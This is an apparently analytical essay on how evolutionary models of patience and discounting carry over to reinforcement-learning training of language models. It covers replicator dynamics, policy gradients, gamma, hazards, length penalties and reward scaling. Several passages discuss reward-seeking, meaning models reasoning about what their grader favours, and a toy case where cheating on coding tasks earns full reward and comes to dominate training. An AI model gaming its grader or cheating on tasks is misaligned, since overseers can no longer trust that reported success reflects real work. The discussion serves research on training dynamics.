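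Explanations based on diet and habitat fit both pairs of species, but two pairs can't rule out other causes. *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice* (Stevens, 2014) compared more species. The larger, longer-lived and wider-ranging of 13 primate species waited longer, according to Innovations Report's *Primates and patience*. Longer-lived animals should be more patient if mortality matters, but these traits tend to occur together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lifespan. Mortality also can't explain why the waits last only seconds or minutes.

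The ranking of species also depends on the test. In Stevens and Stephens's comparison, capuchin monkeys are about as impatient as rats and pigeons. But Paglieri and Addessi (2011), in *Why Capuchins Monkeys (Cebus apella) Have the Patience of a Saint?*, found them significantly more patient than tamarins and marmosets and not significantly different from chimpanzees and bonobos. Some tests require an animal to hold a piece of food without eating it until it can trade for something better. Long-tailed macaques rarely made such trades, and Stolla and Keupp (2024), in *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques*, suspected that the tasty food in their hands distracted them. Individuals also vary widely. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* reports average maximum waits of 29 seconds for African greys and 8 seconds for blue-throated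 macaws, but one of the macaws waited 30 seconds.

People's patience depends greatly on the task. Rosati and colleagues offered people and chimpanzees two pieces of food now or six in two minutes. In their first session, the chimpanzees waited on 72% of trials, and the people on 19%. When other people chose between 20 cents now and 60 cents in two minutes, they waited on 57% of trials. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about larger sums implied that they would wait up to 172 days for $60 rather than take $20 at once.

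The reward triples in all three cases, but participants had to sit through the two-minute waits, whereas someone promised money in 172 days can do other things in the meantime. That difference can't explain why people waited three times as often for coins as for snacks, since both required the same wait. Rosati and colleagues argue that the participants did want more food, because they chose the larger portion 78% of the time when there was no delay. But people can prefer six peanuts to two without valuing them three times as much, so some of the apparent impatience may only reflect how little they wanted the extra four.

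## Does the logic of natural selection carry over to gradient training?

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both make successful variants more common. In an animal population, the variants are inherited types, and a type succeeds by leaving more descendants. In reinforcement learning, the variants are the different actions a model might take in the same situation, and an action succeeds by earning more reward. How far the evolutionary models of patience apply to AI depends on how closely the two processes match.

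### From fitness to reward

Suppose a model playing a mining game can either sell a load of ore at once for 6 points or refine it for ten steps and then sell it for 10. The run has a 2% chance of ending before each step, so refining earns 0.98¹⁰ × 10, or about 8.2 points on average.

Biologists describe competition between types with the replicator equation. If type i has a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a rate fᵢ, and the average growth rate is f̄, then

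dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type gains share if it grows faster than average. The ratio of type i's share to type j's changes at a proportional rate of fᵢ − fⱼ, the difference between their growth rates, however common or rare the two types are.

The simplest model of a policy has one adjustable number, θᵢ, for each strategy and picks strategy i with a probability pᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ). This is called a softmax. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, move these numbers in whichever direction raises the average reward R̄ fastest. For a softmax, that means

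dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄).

The right-hand side is the same as before, with reward in place of growth, but it gives the change in θᵢ instead of the change in pᵢ. As a result, rare strategies spread more slowly than rare types do. With only two strategies, the log of the ratio of their probabilities changes at 2p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of either one. If the model refines its ore in 1% of attempts, refining gains on selling about one-fiftieth as fast as it would under the replicator equation, and at 50% it gains half as fast.

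Measuring the size of a step differently removes this discrepancy. In *A finite-population bound on the selection limit*, Stillwell (2026) recounts Akin and Shahshahani's result that natural selection is a gradient method that climbs towards higher average fitness. It measures each step by how much the shares change, using the Fisher information metric. Machine learning researchers call such a step a natural gradient. Training a softmax policy this way gives dθᵢ/dt = Rᵢ − R̄, so the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some softmax methods take the replicator form, but warns against assuming that the match extends to other kinds of reinforcement learning.

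### Which traits spread

Many strategies can share a trait, such as a willingness to wait. Biologists use the Price equation to split the change in a trait's average into two parts. One part is selection, which depends on how strongly the trait goes together with fitness. The other is transmission, which covers changes in the trait as parents pass it on. For a trait that the model shows in a share q of its attempts, replicator-style training gives a selection part of

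dq/dt = q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A trait can therefore spread without causing success. If the attempts in which the model refines its ore also happen to contain longer written plans, longer plans will spread too. The nearest counterpart to transmission is spillover, in which an update on one task changes what the model does on another.

The behavioural selection model applies this reasoning to what happens inside an AI system. As the essay *Physics of RL* summarises it, patterns of thinking that correlate with high reward become more common during training. Many patterns can earn the same reward, so the outcome also depends on which were common at the start.

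Such arguments have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It starts from the rate at which a model shows a trait and quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. The team verified it across different training pipelines and models.

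*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model thinks about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. In each attempt, the model either thinks about the grader or just does the task. Each approach has its own chance of success, which improves the more the model uses that approach. On a single task, thinking about the grader can win if it starts more successful or improves fast enough to catch up.

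When a model trains on many tasks, practice on one partly carries over to the others. A habit that helps on every task, such as thinking about the grader, is therefore practiced on all of them and can become dominant even if it starts out rare. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks this takes. This result comes from a toy model, which assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does. The model also leaves out the downside of the extra thinking, as a reader points out in the comments.

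The same reasoning applies to patience. A model that always faces the same kind of delay may learn a habit that works only for that kind of delay, like the blue jay with its rule for leaving a patch. If delays and risks differ across hundreds of tasks, training reinforces a general way of weighing time on all of them. Varied training should therefore make a model more likely to have something like a single discount function.

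Evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and another authority, such as users or the law, favored a different one. Copies from later stages chose the behavior the grader favored more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find this effect. Neither experiment varied the range of training tasks, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

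### How starting tendencies shape the outcome

Suppose the chance of the mining game ending before each step rises to 10%. Refined ore is now worth only 3.5 points on average, so the model should sell at once. It might do so because it predicts that the run will end soon or because it gives less weight to later points, and the sale and the reward are the same in either case.

Say that an untrained model fails to sell its ore in 90% of attempts, sells because it expects an early end in 6%, and sells because it prefers early points in 4%. Here is how those shares change as it learns to sell:

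| Failed attempts | Policy gradient: expects an early end | Policy gradient: prefers early points | Replicator: expects an early end | Replicator: prefers early points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 54% | 36% |
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 59% | 40% |

Under the replicator equation, the two reasons keep their ratio of three to two because they earn the same reward. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the more common one almost takes over, because each update to a strategy is proportional to its probability and so an early lead grows. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, proves that if two strategies tie for the highest reward and some other strategy earns less, the more common of the two always extends its lead in a softmax trained on the exact gradient.

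A strategy that earns less reward can also win for a while if it starts out more common. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of coding tasks, while cheating always gets full reward. If the two start out equally common, the model learns to cheat, but if cheating starts out rare enough, it first learns to work honestly and turns to cheating only with much more training. Real training also works from small random samples, so a few lucky draws early on can decide which strategy takes over, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that large language models behave the same way.

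If they do, pretraining matters a great deal for time preference. Language models begin reinforcement learning after learning to imitate vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people's attitudes to saving, waiting and risk. A model could keep a time preference it picked up there, so long as that preference barely reduces its reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that rewards can only act on what a model tries. If a model would try a particular way of thinking once in a million attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that it will do so in 10,000 attempts.

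Animals also inherit a starting point, and evolution can only select among the mutations that occur. But the biological models assume that selection has had time to find the best type, while a training run may stop long before that point.

### Three clocks

Animals age and their rivals multiply in the same calendar time, so if a parent delays a birth by a year, the rest of the population has a year to grow. Training has three separate timescales. Steps pass within an episode, updates follow batches of episodes, and developers replace models over months.

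Points earned at steps 3 and 300 of an episode usually enter the same update. Selling ore early doesn't make the strategy spread to other episodes any sooner, so ordinary episodic training has no counterpart to population growth within an episode. Early points may still be worth more if the model can spend them on better tools, but that extra value comes from the game's rules and is already counted in the final score.

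An animal that breeds twice as often can take over a population even if each litter is no better. Short episodes don't gain the same advantage in gradient training. Even if the software can finish ten short attempts in the time one long attempt takes, the update compares each attempt's score with the average, so a strategy that scores below average becomes less likely however often the model tries it.

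Danger affects the discount rate differently in training because there is no population growth. A predator that killed at all ages left the early breeders' discount rate unchanged, because their early young faced the same danger as a parent that waited. In the mining game, by contrast, the model keeps the points it has already scored if the episode ends early. When the hazard rises from 2% to 10% per step, the value of refining falls from 8.2 points to 3.5, while selling at once is still worth 6. A constant hazard within an episode therefore adds its full size to the discount rate that training rewards, even if every strategy faces the same hazard.

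The hazard cancels out again if an early end wipes out the whole score. Suppose the game lasts fifty steps and the model gets its points only if it reaches the end. If the game ends early, the model loses the points for ore it has sold as well as the ore still in the furnace. Both options lose the same fraction of their expected value, so refining is better at any hazard. The hazard can favor selling early only if the model keeps its early gains when the game ends.

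A strategy that scores well early in training becomes more common with each update, so it gets more practice and its lead grows. This favors strategies that are quick to learn, which aren't necessarily the ones that earn reward early in an episode. A model might learn within a few updates to wait two hundred steps for a reward, but need thousands of updates to learn a strategy that earns reward immediately.

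Selection over calendar time is closer to biological selection, but what reproduces is a training recipe. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recipes as a Wright–Fisher population, a standard model in which fitter members of each generation are more likely to be parents of the next. Developers who copy successful recipes would do something similar. But all recipes in a Wright–Fisher population reproduce at the same time, so a recipe gains nothing by being ready early. If developers instead built on whatever worked first, this would favour recipes that give results quickly, but it wouldn't by itself make the resulting models impatient about rewards within an episode.

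Some learning systems do have a real population. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, model groups of agents, such as tiny robots, that copy each other's policies. When two of them meet, the one with the higher reward is more likely to pass its policy to the other, with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(α × difference in reward)),

where α sets how much the difference matters. If α is 1 and one agent's reward is higher by 1, it becomes the teacher 88% of the time. A policy that proves itself sooner can spread sooner, and its new users can teach others in turn. Delay should therefore carry a cost in such a group even if nothing ever goes wrong, as it does in a growing animal population.

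### What training adds up

Gradient training has no population growth, so it also avoids an objection to hazard-based models of discounting. Robson and Samuelson object that Sozou's model and Dasgupta and Maskin's both assume that evolution favours whatever maximises total undiscounted consumption. Under that assumption, a berry counts the same whenever an animal eats it, and the only reason to eat it sooner is that it might be lost.

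Robson and Samuelson instead derive the goal from population growth, and their animals discount the future even without uncertainty. If none of the early breeders died before their last fertile age, a hazard model would give them a discount rate of zero, but under Robson and Samuelson's model they would still discount at 40.5% a year because the population would be growing by half every year.

This is a good objection to hazard models of animals, but it has much less force for reinforcement learning. When gamma is 1, as it is in nearly all training software for language models, the algorithm is designed to raise the expected total reward of an episode without discounting. The assumption that Robson and Samuelson reject for evolution is therefore nearly accurate for episodic training. It stops being accurate if developers set gamma below 1, and some algorithms also depart from it by rescaling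 each group of scores by how much they vary.

Shared luck also has a different effect in training. The animal population that multiplied by 1.8 in good years and by 0.2 in bad ones shrank by 40% a year in the long run, so it would lose to a type that always multiplies by 0.9. Suppose two strategies in training earn those same numbers as rewards, with all attempts in a batch sharing the same luck. The updates add up differences in reward instead of multiplying growth factors. The first strategy earns 0.9 more than the second in good batches and 0.7 less in bad ones, so with small updates it wins.

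Sozou's argument is more robust in training than in nature because a training algorithm that adds up rewards averages over the hazards whether or not parallel episodes share them. In nature, good and bad years that affect everyone can undo this averaging.

The algorithm strengthens tendencies that raised total reward in training. Those tendencies can have other aims or none, so a trained model does not necessarily want to maximise its total reward.

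### Who gets the credit, and who sets the goal

A policy can also become impatient because late rewards are hard to learn from. Natural selection acts on whole lives, without isolating the effect of any one meal or escape. Many algorithms for training language models similarly give every token in a response the same credit, so an action's real effect becomes clear only after averaging over many attempts.

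Suppose an action adds 1 point to the final score, and each of the next hundred actions adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total noise has a standard deviation of 10, so detecting the benefit takes about a hundred times as many episodes as it would if only one noisy action followed. If training stops too soon, the model may have learned to get early rewards but not late ones. Its choices would then look like discounting, even though training gave late rewards full weight.

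Some algorithms estimate how much each action contributed to the outcome. This can speed up learning about delays, but it can also introduce a bias, for instance if the algorithm credits actions mainly for what happens soon afterwards. Evolution has no such rule for crediting actions, but it has time for even a slight benefit to spread over thousands of generations.

People also choose what training rewards, which makes it more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders can select for calmer dogs, and developers who notice that a model gives up on long jobs can reward it more for finishing them. Robson and Samuelson can derive a discount rate from births and deaths because reproduction is the only measure of success. No similar calculation gives a natural discount rate for an AI system, because the rate depends on what its developers reward, and they can change that.

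### What is being selected?

A more basic objection to the evolutionary analogy is that it isn't clear what the competing variants are in gradient training. Biologists can count animals and trace which offspring inherited which gene, but a neural network is one object whose millions or billions of parameters change together.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) develops this criticism in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, which discusses "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits, or working parts of a network, compete to survive training. The author first thought the idea only needed a precise way to mark where one circuit ends and another begins, but now thinks this is the hard part, because the predictions change greatly with how one defines a circuit and its environment, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent with one another.

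The mining game has the same problem. Suppose a model learns to sell its ore at once. Training might have selected a habit of selling ore or a general preference for early rewards. Either would produce the same behavior in the game, but only the general preference would also lead the model to give up early on a long piece of research. Calling the process selection doesn't settle which one the model learned.

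The best reply is that many predictions don't require identifying the parts. A hazard has the same effect on expected reward whatever goes on inside the network. To use the formula for how a trait spreads, researchers only have to sort attempts by whether they show the trait, which they can do by reading them. Trait Selection Decomposition likewise works with the rates of traits. So evolutionary reasoning can predict which trade-offs training will reward between sooner and later outcomes, and roughly how fast the behaviour will spread.

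But the reply covers only situations like those in training. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* describes the Price equation as accounting, not a law of how things evolve. The equation can show that patience spread along with reward in one set of tasks, but not what the model will do in another. To predict that, researchers need to know why the model behaves as it does, or at least test it in situations where different reasons would lead to different choices.

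### A belief about risk or a preference for sooner rewards?

The earlier table shows the most important case for time preference. A model that sells immediately in a dangerous game may have learned that runs tend to end early, or it may have come to care less about later points.

Robson and Samuelson note that economists usually separate what someone wants from what is possible, and count risk as part of what is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose instead that evolution built past risks into what people want, so people are impatient even when a reward is certain. Robson and Samuelson accept that this may have happened, but prefer to check first whether the behaviour can be explained without assuming so.

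Training can't easily separate the two because only their combined effect influences the model's choices. With a true hazard of 10% per step, the best policy weights each further step by 0.9. A model can reach that figure by expecting a 10% hazard, by discounting at 10% with no thought of risk, or by some mixture. This is what refined ore would be worth to three such models, compared with 6 points for selling at once:

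| What the model has learned | In training | After it learns that runs no longer end early |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a 10% hazard, no preference for early points | 3.5 | 10 |
| Expects a 6% hazard, discounts by a further 4% | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Expects no hazard, discounts by 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three sell at once during training. When the danger is gone, the first two refine their ore and the third still sells.

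Geodesic has a toy model of this kind of divergence, in which a model starts with three patterns of thinking. One usually fails, and the other two succeed equally often in training but lead to different behavior in new situations. The starting mix of the two successful patterns determines which one dominates, and so what the model does later, but the training curves look identical whatever the mix. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) draws on *Physics of RL* to make a similar distinction between actions and motivations. Rewarding an action also strengthens whatever motivation produced it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on in that context. Training on a dangerous game may therefore strengthen a model's belief in danger if it already tends to reason about risk, or make it more impatient if it starts out impatient.

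Developers could make the model more likely to form a belief by varying the danger and letting the model see how high the danger is. A model that discounts by 10% regardless of the danger level would then sell in the safer games too, and earn 6 points instead of a possible 8.2.

Telling a model that the danger is gone may not be enough to separate its belief about the hazard from a real preference, because the model may not believe it. The test should also let the model see that runs keep going. Sozou's uncertain animal, starting with an average expected hazard of 10% per step, would expect less than 1% after a hundred safe steps. But a model that has met exactly the same hazard in millions of episodes may be so sure of it that a hundred safe steps barely change its estimate. It would keep selling its ore early, and for a while nobody could tell whether the cause was this belief or a real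 preference.

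## Which features of a training run would steepen or flatten discounting?

A model that sells its ore early may expect danger or dislike waiting. Either way, it gives later rewards less weight in its choices. Training can raise or lower that weight, and a small calculation shows when each happens.

### An agent with one adjustable number

Take an agent that multiplies the value of a reward by a learned factor d for each step of delay. It can have a reward a now or a larger reward b after k steps, so waiting is worth b × dᵏ to it. It waits with probability

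p = σ(B × (b dᵏ − a)).

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The larger B is, the more consistently the agent picks the option it prefers.

If the episode survives each step with probability s, the agent's average reward is

R̄ = (1 − p)a + p b sᵏ = a + p(b sᵏ − a).

Training moves d in whichever direction raises R̄. Since d affects R̄ only through p, the slope is

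dR̄/dd = p(1 − p) × B b k dᵏ⁻¹ × (b sᵏ − a).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the slope has the sign of b sᵏ − a. Training therefore makes the agent more patient if waiting earns more reward on average, and less patient if it earns less. If the choice is between 1 point now and 2 points in ten steps, waiting earns more on average when 2s¹⁰ is greater than 1. That requires s above 0.933, or a hazard below about 6.7% per step.

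Training on a single trade-off pushes d in one direction without settling it at a particular value. At a hazard of 5%, the 2 points are worth waiting for, so training keeps raising d past 0.95, although the push weakens as p approaches 1. Pushing d back down requires other trade-offs in which waiting isn't worthwhile.

In the next table, the hazard is 5% per step, and the agent chooses sharply between 1 point now and a larger reward in ten steps. Waiting gives the higher expected reward if the later reward is more than 1.67 points.

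| Later rewards in training | Values of d that always favour the better option |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 0.871 |
| 1.2 and 4 | 0.871 to 0.982 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 0.933 to 0.960 |
| 1.6 and 1.75 | 0.946 to 0.954 |

Many different trade-offs, some of them close calls, therefore pull d towards s, while easy ones barely constrain it. In the second row, the agent would score equally well with any weight from one in a million to 16% on a reward 100 steps away. Fedus and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which the same path is best in the short and the long run, so every discount function leads to the same best policy.

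Training also changes B. An agent that already favors the better option earns more by choosing it more consistently. As its choices become more consistent, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero, and so does the pressure on d. When d is 0.95 and B is 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.11 for a later reward of 2 and less than a millionth for a later reward of 4. An agent can therefore get all its training choices right and stop learning while d is still far from s.

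Another problem is that very impatient agents rarely wait, so training can rarely reward them for waiting. Suppose nothing ever goes wrong and the later reward is 10 points after 100 steps. An agent with a d of 0.9 values that reward at 0.0003 points, so with B at 10 it waits in about 5 of every 100,000 attempts. If learned discounting behaves like this, training with long delays makes agents more patient only if they are already fairly patient, and developers would do better to lengthen the delays gradually.

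Real models don't have a single number d, but more varied training makes them more likely to learn something like it. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that current agent training uses about a million environments, and reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pre-training. This gives weak pressures longer to act. But those environments may not include many close choices between sooner and later outcomes. If most of them reward finishing a task and offer nothing for stopping early, they resemble the first row of the table.

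### Gamma below 1

When γ is below 1, the slope has the same sign as b(γs)ᵏ − a, and training on varied trade-offs moves d towards γs. The corresponding rates, −ln γ and −ln s, add together, as population growth and mortality do in animals. γ corresponds to population growth because it makes later rewards count for less even when there is no risk of losing them.

How much this matters depends on how far gamma is from 1. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* derives

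discounted reward ≈ P × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where P is the chance of success and L is the average length of a successful answer. With gamma close enough to 1, P decides which policy is best, and length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. Below some threshold, training starts to give up accuracy for speed.

That threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems in 200 tokens or 85% in 400. The longer method is worth more only if gamma is above about 0.9997. At 0.999, which seems like mild discounting, the shorter method is worth 0.65 and the longer one 0.57.

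The experiments in that paper fit this pattern. Discounting shortened the answers of one model, Phi-4, by 33% to 43% on four sets of difficult problems, while accuracy rose on three sets and fell slightly on the fourth. In a smaller model tested on school mathematics, lower gammas reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. When the discount covered the whole response instead of just the reasoning, models sometimes also shortened their responses by leaving out required formatting or dropping zeros from long numbers.

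Agents that carry out long tasks lose more from discounting. Ma and colleagues tested GiGPO, a rival to their own method that uses a gamma of 0.95 by default. Raising gamma to 1, which removes discounting, made no difference to the smallest model, but it raised the share of completed tasks from 70% to 75% for the mid-sized model and from 57% to 74% for the largest.

A model that does shorter work isn't necessarily impatient. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides the closest evidence of impatience. When researchers lowered the discount factor (gamma) for the correctness reward alone, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead immediately to a correct answer, as an agent that had learned steep discounting should. But the experiment covered only reasoning, so the habit might not extend to choices between rewards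 that arrive at different times.

Because nearly all training software for language models sets gamma to 1, this source of impatience is mostly absent today.

### Random endings and step limits

A random ending enters the calculation directly through s. For a language model, a can be the chance that an answer given now is right, say 60%, and b the chance after k more tokens of thought, say 75% after 2,000. Thinking longer is then worthwhile only if the hazard is below about one in 9,000 per token. The hazard cancelled out in the version of the mining game where every attempt had to last fifty steps, but it matters here because the model can reduce its risk by answering sooner.

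Most training runs set a fixed limit on the length of an episode. Ma and colleagues' agents work until they declare the task complete or run out of turns. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* capped answers at 786 tokens for school mathematics and 4,096 for harder problems. *APRIL* (2025) measured response lengths under a cap of 32,768 tokens and found that more than half of the responses ended within a few thousand, while a long tail came close to the cap. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on much longer sequences, of up to a million tokens, with a substantial share of both pre-training and post-training at very long lengths.

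A fixed limit on episode length corresponds to the last fertile age in biology. If a model has learned or been told the limit, rewards before it keep their full weight and rewards after it have none, so the model should hurry only near the end of the episode. Since most responses finish long before the limit, only the longest ones train this behavior.

A hidden limit on episode length acts more like a hazard. Suppose each episode ends at a random step between 1 and 100, all equally likely. After t steps, the chance of ending at the next one is 1/(100 − t), which is 1% at the start, 2% after fifty steps and 10% after ninety. Because each step survived brings the latest possible ending closer, the best policy becomes less patient as the episode goes on. This is the opposite of Sozou's result, in which surviving is evidence of safety.

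### Length and time penalties

Developers can also subtract a fixed amount c from the reward for every step. If there is no hazard, waiting k more steps for b is then better than taking a when b − ck is greater than a. The agent should continue as long as each further step adds more than c to its reward, much as a woodpecker leaves a tree when it could do better elsewhere.

A penalty has a different signature from gamma. If c is 0.05, a ten-step wait costs half a point, however much is at stake:

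| Reward now | Later reward needed | Apparent discount rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.5% |

In an experiment, such an agent would seem to discount small rewards much more steeply than large ones. Tannira and Bettencourt list the same pattern among the well-known anomalies in human choices. Gamma can't produce this pattern because it shrinks rewards of every size by the same fraction. Testing a trained model with small and large stakes could therefore help show which kind of pressure shaped it.

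Penalties also apply to failures. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem if it thinks for another 1,000 tokens, and no chance if it stops. A penalty of 0.0002 per token subtracts 0.2 points, which is more than the expected gain of 0.1, so the model should stop. A gamma that removes 20% of the reward over the same distance leaves an expected gain of 0.08, so the model should continue. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may learn to end its response early to avoid the penalty, and then never find out how to solve the problem. Very small penalties are less of a concern. In tasks with right-or-wrong answers, they have the same tie-breaking effect as a gamma near 1.

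No single length penalty suits every task. *DARTS* (2026) reports that correct responses are shorter on average than wrong ones on some prompts, but longer on complex problems such as difficult proofs. This doesn't prove that extra length helps, because a model may also write more when it can't find a solution. But if longer thought does help on difficult problems, a uniform penalty trains the model to stop too soon where patience is most useful.

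### Long tasks that repay early investment

Animals that gain a lot by growing first should breed late. Similarly, a programming agent may spend many steps building tests that earn nothing by themselves but improve the final program. For waiting to look worthwhile, d must be above (a/b)^(1/k), and this minimum rises with the delay. The table shows it for a reward that doubles:

| Steps until the doubled reward | Smallest d that favours waiting | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away at that d |
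|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | Practically none |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 50% |

Long tasks of this kind should flatten discounting, at least up to about their own length. The gamma experiments support this indirectly, since agents trained with a lower gamma did worse mainly on tasks that needed many steps. They show that agents need a higher gamma to learn long tasks, but not that training on long tasks makes a model patient in general.

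A task that gives the whole reward at the end puts pressure on d only if it also offers a tempting shortcut, such as a quick fix that passes the final check three times in ten. If stopping early gains nothing, a is zero, and even an agent with a very low d prefers to carry on.

Partial credit can supply a sooner reward. The method of Ma and colleagues gives up to half a point in proportion to the share of a task's checks that pass, plus one point for full success. An attempt that passes nine of ten checks gets 0.45, and a complete one gets 1.5. The total depends only on the final state, and when gamma is 1, a turn that just reads information gets the same credit as the turn after it. Preparation therefore doesn't reduce the reward when an attempt has time to spare. But if the turn limit is close, the model can secure some reward by passing the easy checks first, and training may favour this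 over preparation that might not produce results in time.

Finding things out is an investment too. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse an agent that can pull a safe lever, which always pays F, or a risky one, which pays 1 every time if it is good and nothing if it is bad. With ψ for the chance that it is good, one pull settles the matter. In a task that never ends, exploring is worthwhile if

F < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

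If the safe lever gives a reward of 0.8 and the risky one has a 20% chance of being good, trying the risky lever is worthwhile only if gamma is above 0.9375. An agent that learned to discount more steeply would never try it. Environments where early exploration increases reward for the rest of the episode should therefore favour patience.

Training on tasks where early resources multiply should make an agent hurry to acquire resources but put off finishing, much as a growing animal wants food immediately but postpones breeding. The agent would look impatient in a test that offered it resources, even if it had learned to wait a long time for its final score.

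### Hazards that differ between environments

Suppose half of the training environments have a hazard of 2% per step and half have 20%, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. The chance that a reward k steps away survives, sᵏ, must then be averaged over the environments. That average is 46% for a reward ten steps away and 18% for one fifty steps away. An agent limited to a single discount factor d would need a d of 0.926 to value the first reward correctly and 0.967 to value the second, so its d would depend on which delays were common in training.

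A neural network can learn a more flexible rule. The rule that earns the most reward has the falling discount rate that Sozou derived, and the network could approach it by learning separate weights for short and long delays. Fedus and colleagues built the discount function into their network, so their results don't show whether networks learn this rule by themselves.

If dangerous environments look different from safe ones, the agent can learn a d near 0.98 for the safe ones and near 0.80 for the dangerous ones. Robson and Robalino's animals adjust to current conditions in the same way. Varied hazards with clear cues therefore put little pressure on any general time preference. The model's patience should depend on what its surroundings look like, and its behaviour in an unfamiliar environment should depend on which training environment it resembles.

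### Noisy rewards

Training that simply averages rewards doesn't favour steady rewards over fluctuating ones with the same average, whereas people who dislike fluctuations do. Only the average later reward enters b sᵏ − a, so noise in that reward doesn't change the direction of learning.

A common way of scaling rewards can change the direction, however. GRPO, a widely used training method, makes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts take 2 points at once and two wait for a gamble that pays 10 points a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Waiting pays 2.5 points on average, so it is the better choice. Here is the average credit that the two waiting attempts receive:

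| Gambles that pay off | Chance | Credit before dividing | Credit after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | −1 | −1 |
| One | 38% | +1.5 | +0.39 |
| Both | 6% | +4 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.25 | −0.35 |

Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the rare large wins, so training now pushes the agent towards the immediate reward. More generally, this scaling favours the option that usually gives the higher reward. It would push the agent to wait for a reward that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous, even if its average were lower. When rewards are either 1 or 0, as in many language-model tasks, the scaling changes how strongly training pushes the agent but not the direction.

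### Rewards that lose value

A reward can spoil before the agent collects it. If it loses 3% of its value per step, the effect on training is the same as that of a 3% hazard per step, and d should fall by the same amount. This doesn't hold if the agent can see which rewards spoil and learns to hurry only for those.

Losing value after collection is different. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, use the example of a car dealer whose stock gets less valuable every day. The dealer's score adds up the value of the whole stock at each step, discounted by a factor λ per step, while each car keeps a fraction γ of its value from one step to the next. Every car then contributes its initial value multiplied by

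1/(1 − λγ),

whenever the dealer bought it. Since this number is the same for all cars, depreciation doesn't change which policy is best.

But this result depends on the dealer's stock counting at every step. If only the final stock counted, depreciation would favour buying late, because a car bought on the first day would lose more value by the end than one bought on the last. In many agent tasks, the reward depends only on the final state. An agent that has to report current prices, for example, does better to look them up just before it finishes. Training on such tasks would reward delaying some steps, the reverse of discounting.

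### When quick responses supply more of the data

*DORA* (2026) reports that the longest 1% of responses are more than ten times as long as the median, and *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest response in a batch can be 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one. In synchronous training, these long responses leave much of the hardware idle, because the software updates the model only after every response is finished. Asynchronous training keeps updating the model while long responses are still in progress.

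This could bring back a little of the advantage that short generations have in biology. For the softmax policy of the last section, let qᵢ be the share of strategy i in the data that training actually uses. Its number θᵢ then changes at a rate proportional to

qᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward in those data. Say that a model solves a problem by a quick method in 20% of attempts, solves it by a slow method in another 20%, and fails in the rest. If the software discards half of the slow attempts, training strengthens the quick method twice as fast, although both always succeed.

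Asynchronous collection causes a lasting bias toward quick responses only if the software discards, shortens or restarts the slow ones. If each machine starts a new response when it finishes one, and training uses them all, quick responses dominate only the first batches. After that, the mix of finished responses matches what the model produces.

Restarting interrupted responses from scratch would bias the training data towards short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a computing cluster where hardware failures are common and more urgent jobs can interrupt any running task. With one interruption per 50,000 tokens on average, a 1,000-token response has a 98% chance of finishing undisturbed, while a 30,000-token response has a 55% chance. A model that attempted both equally often would end up with 64% short responses in its data. DeepSeek's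 system avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted response can continue where it stopped.

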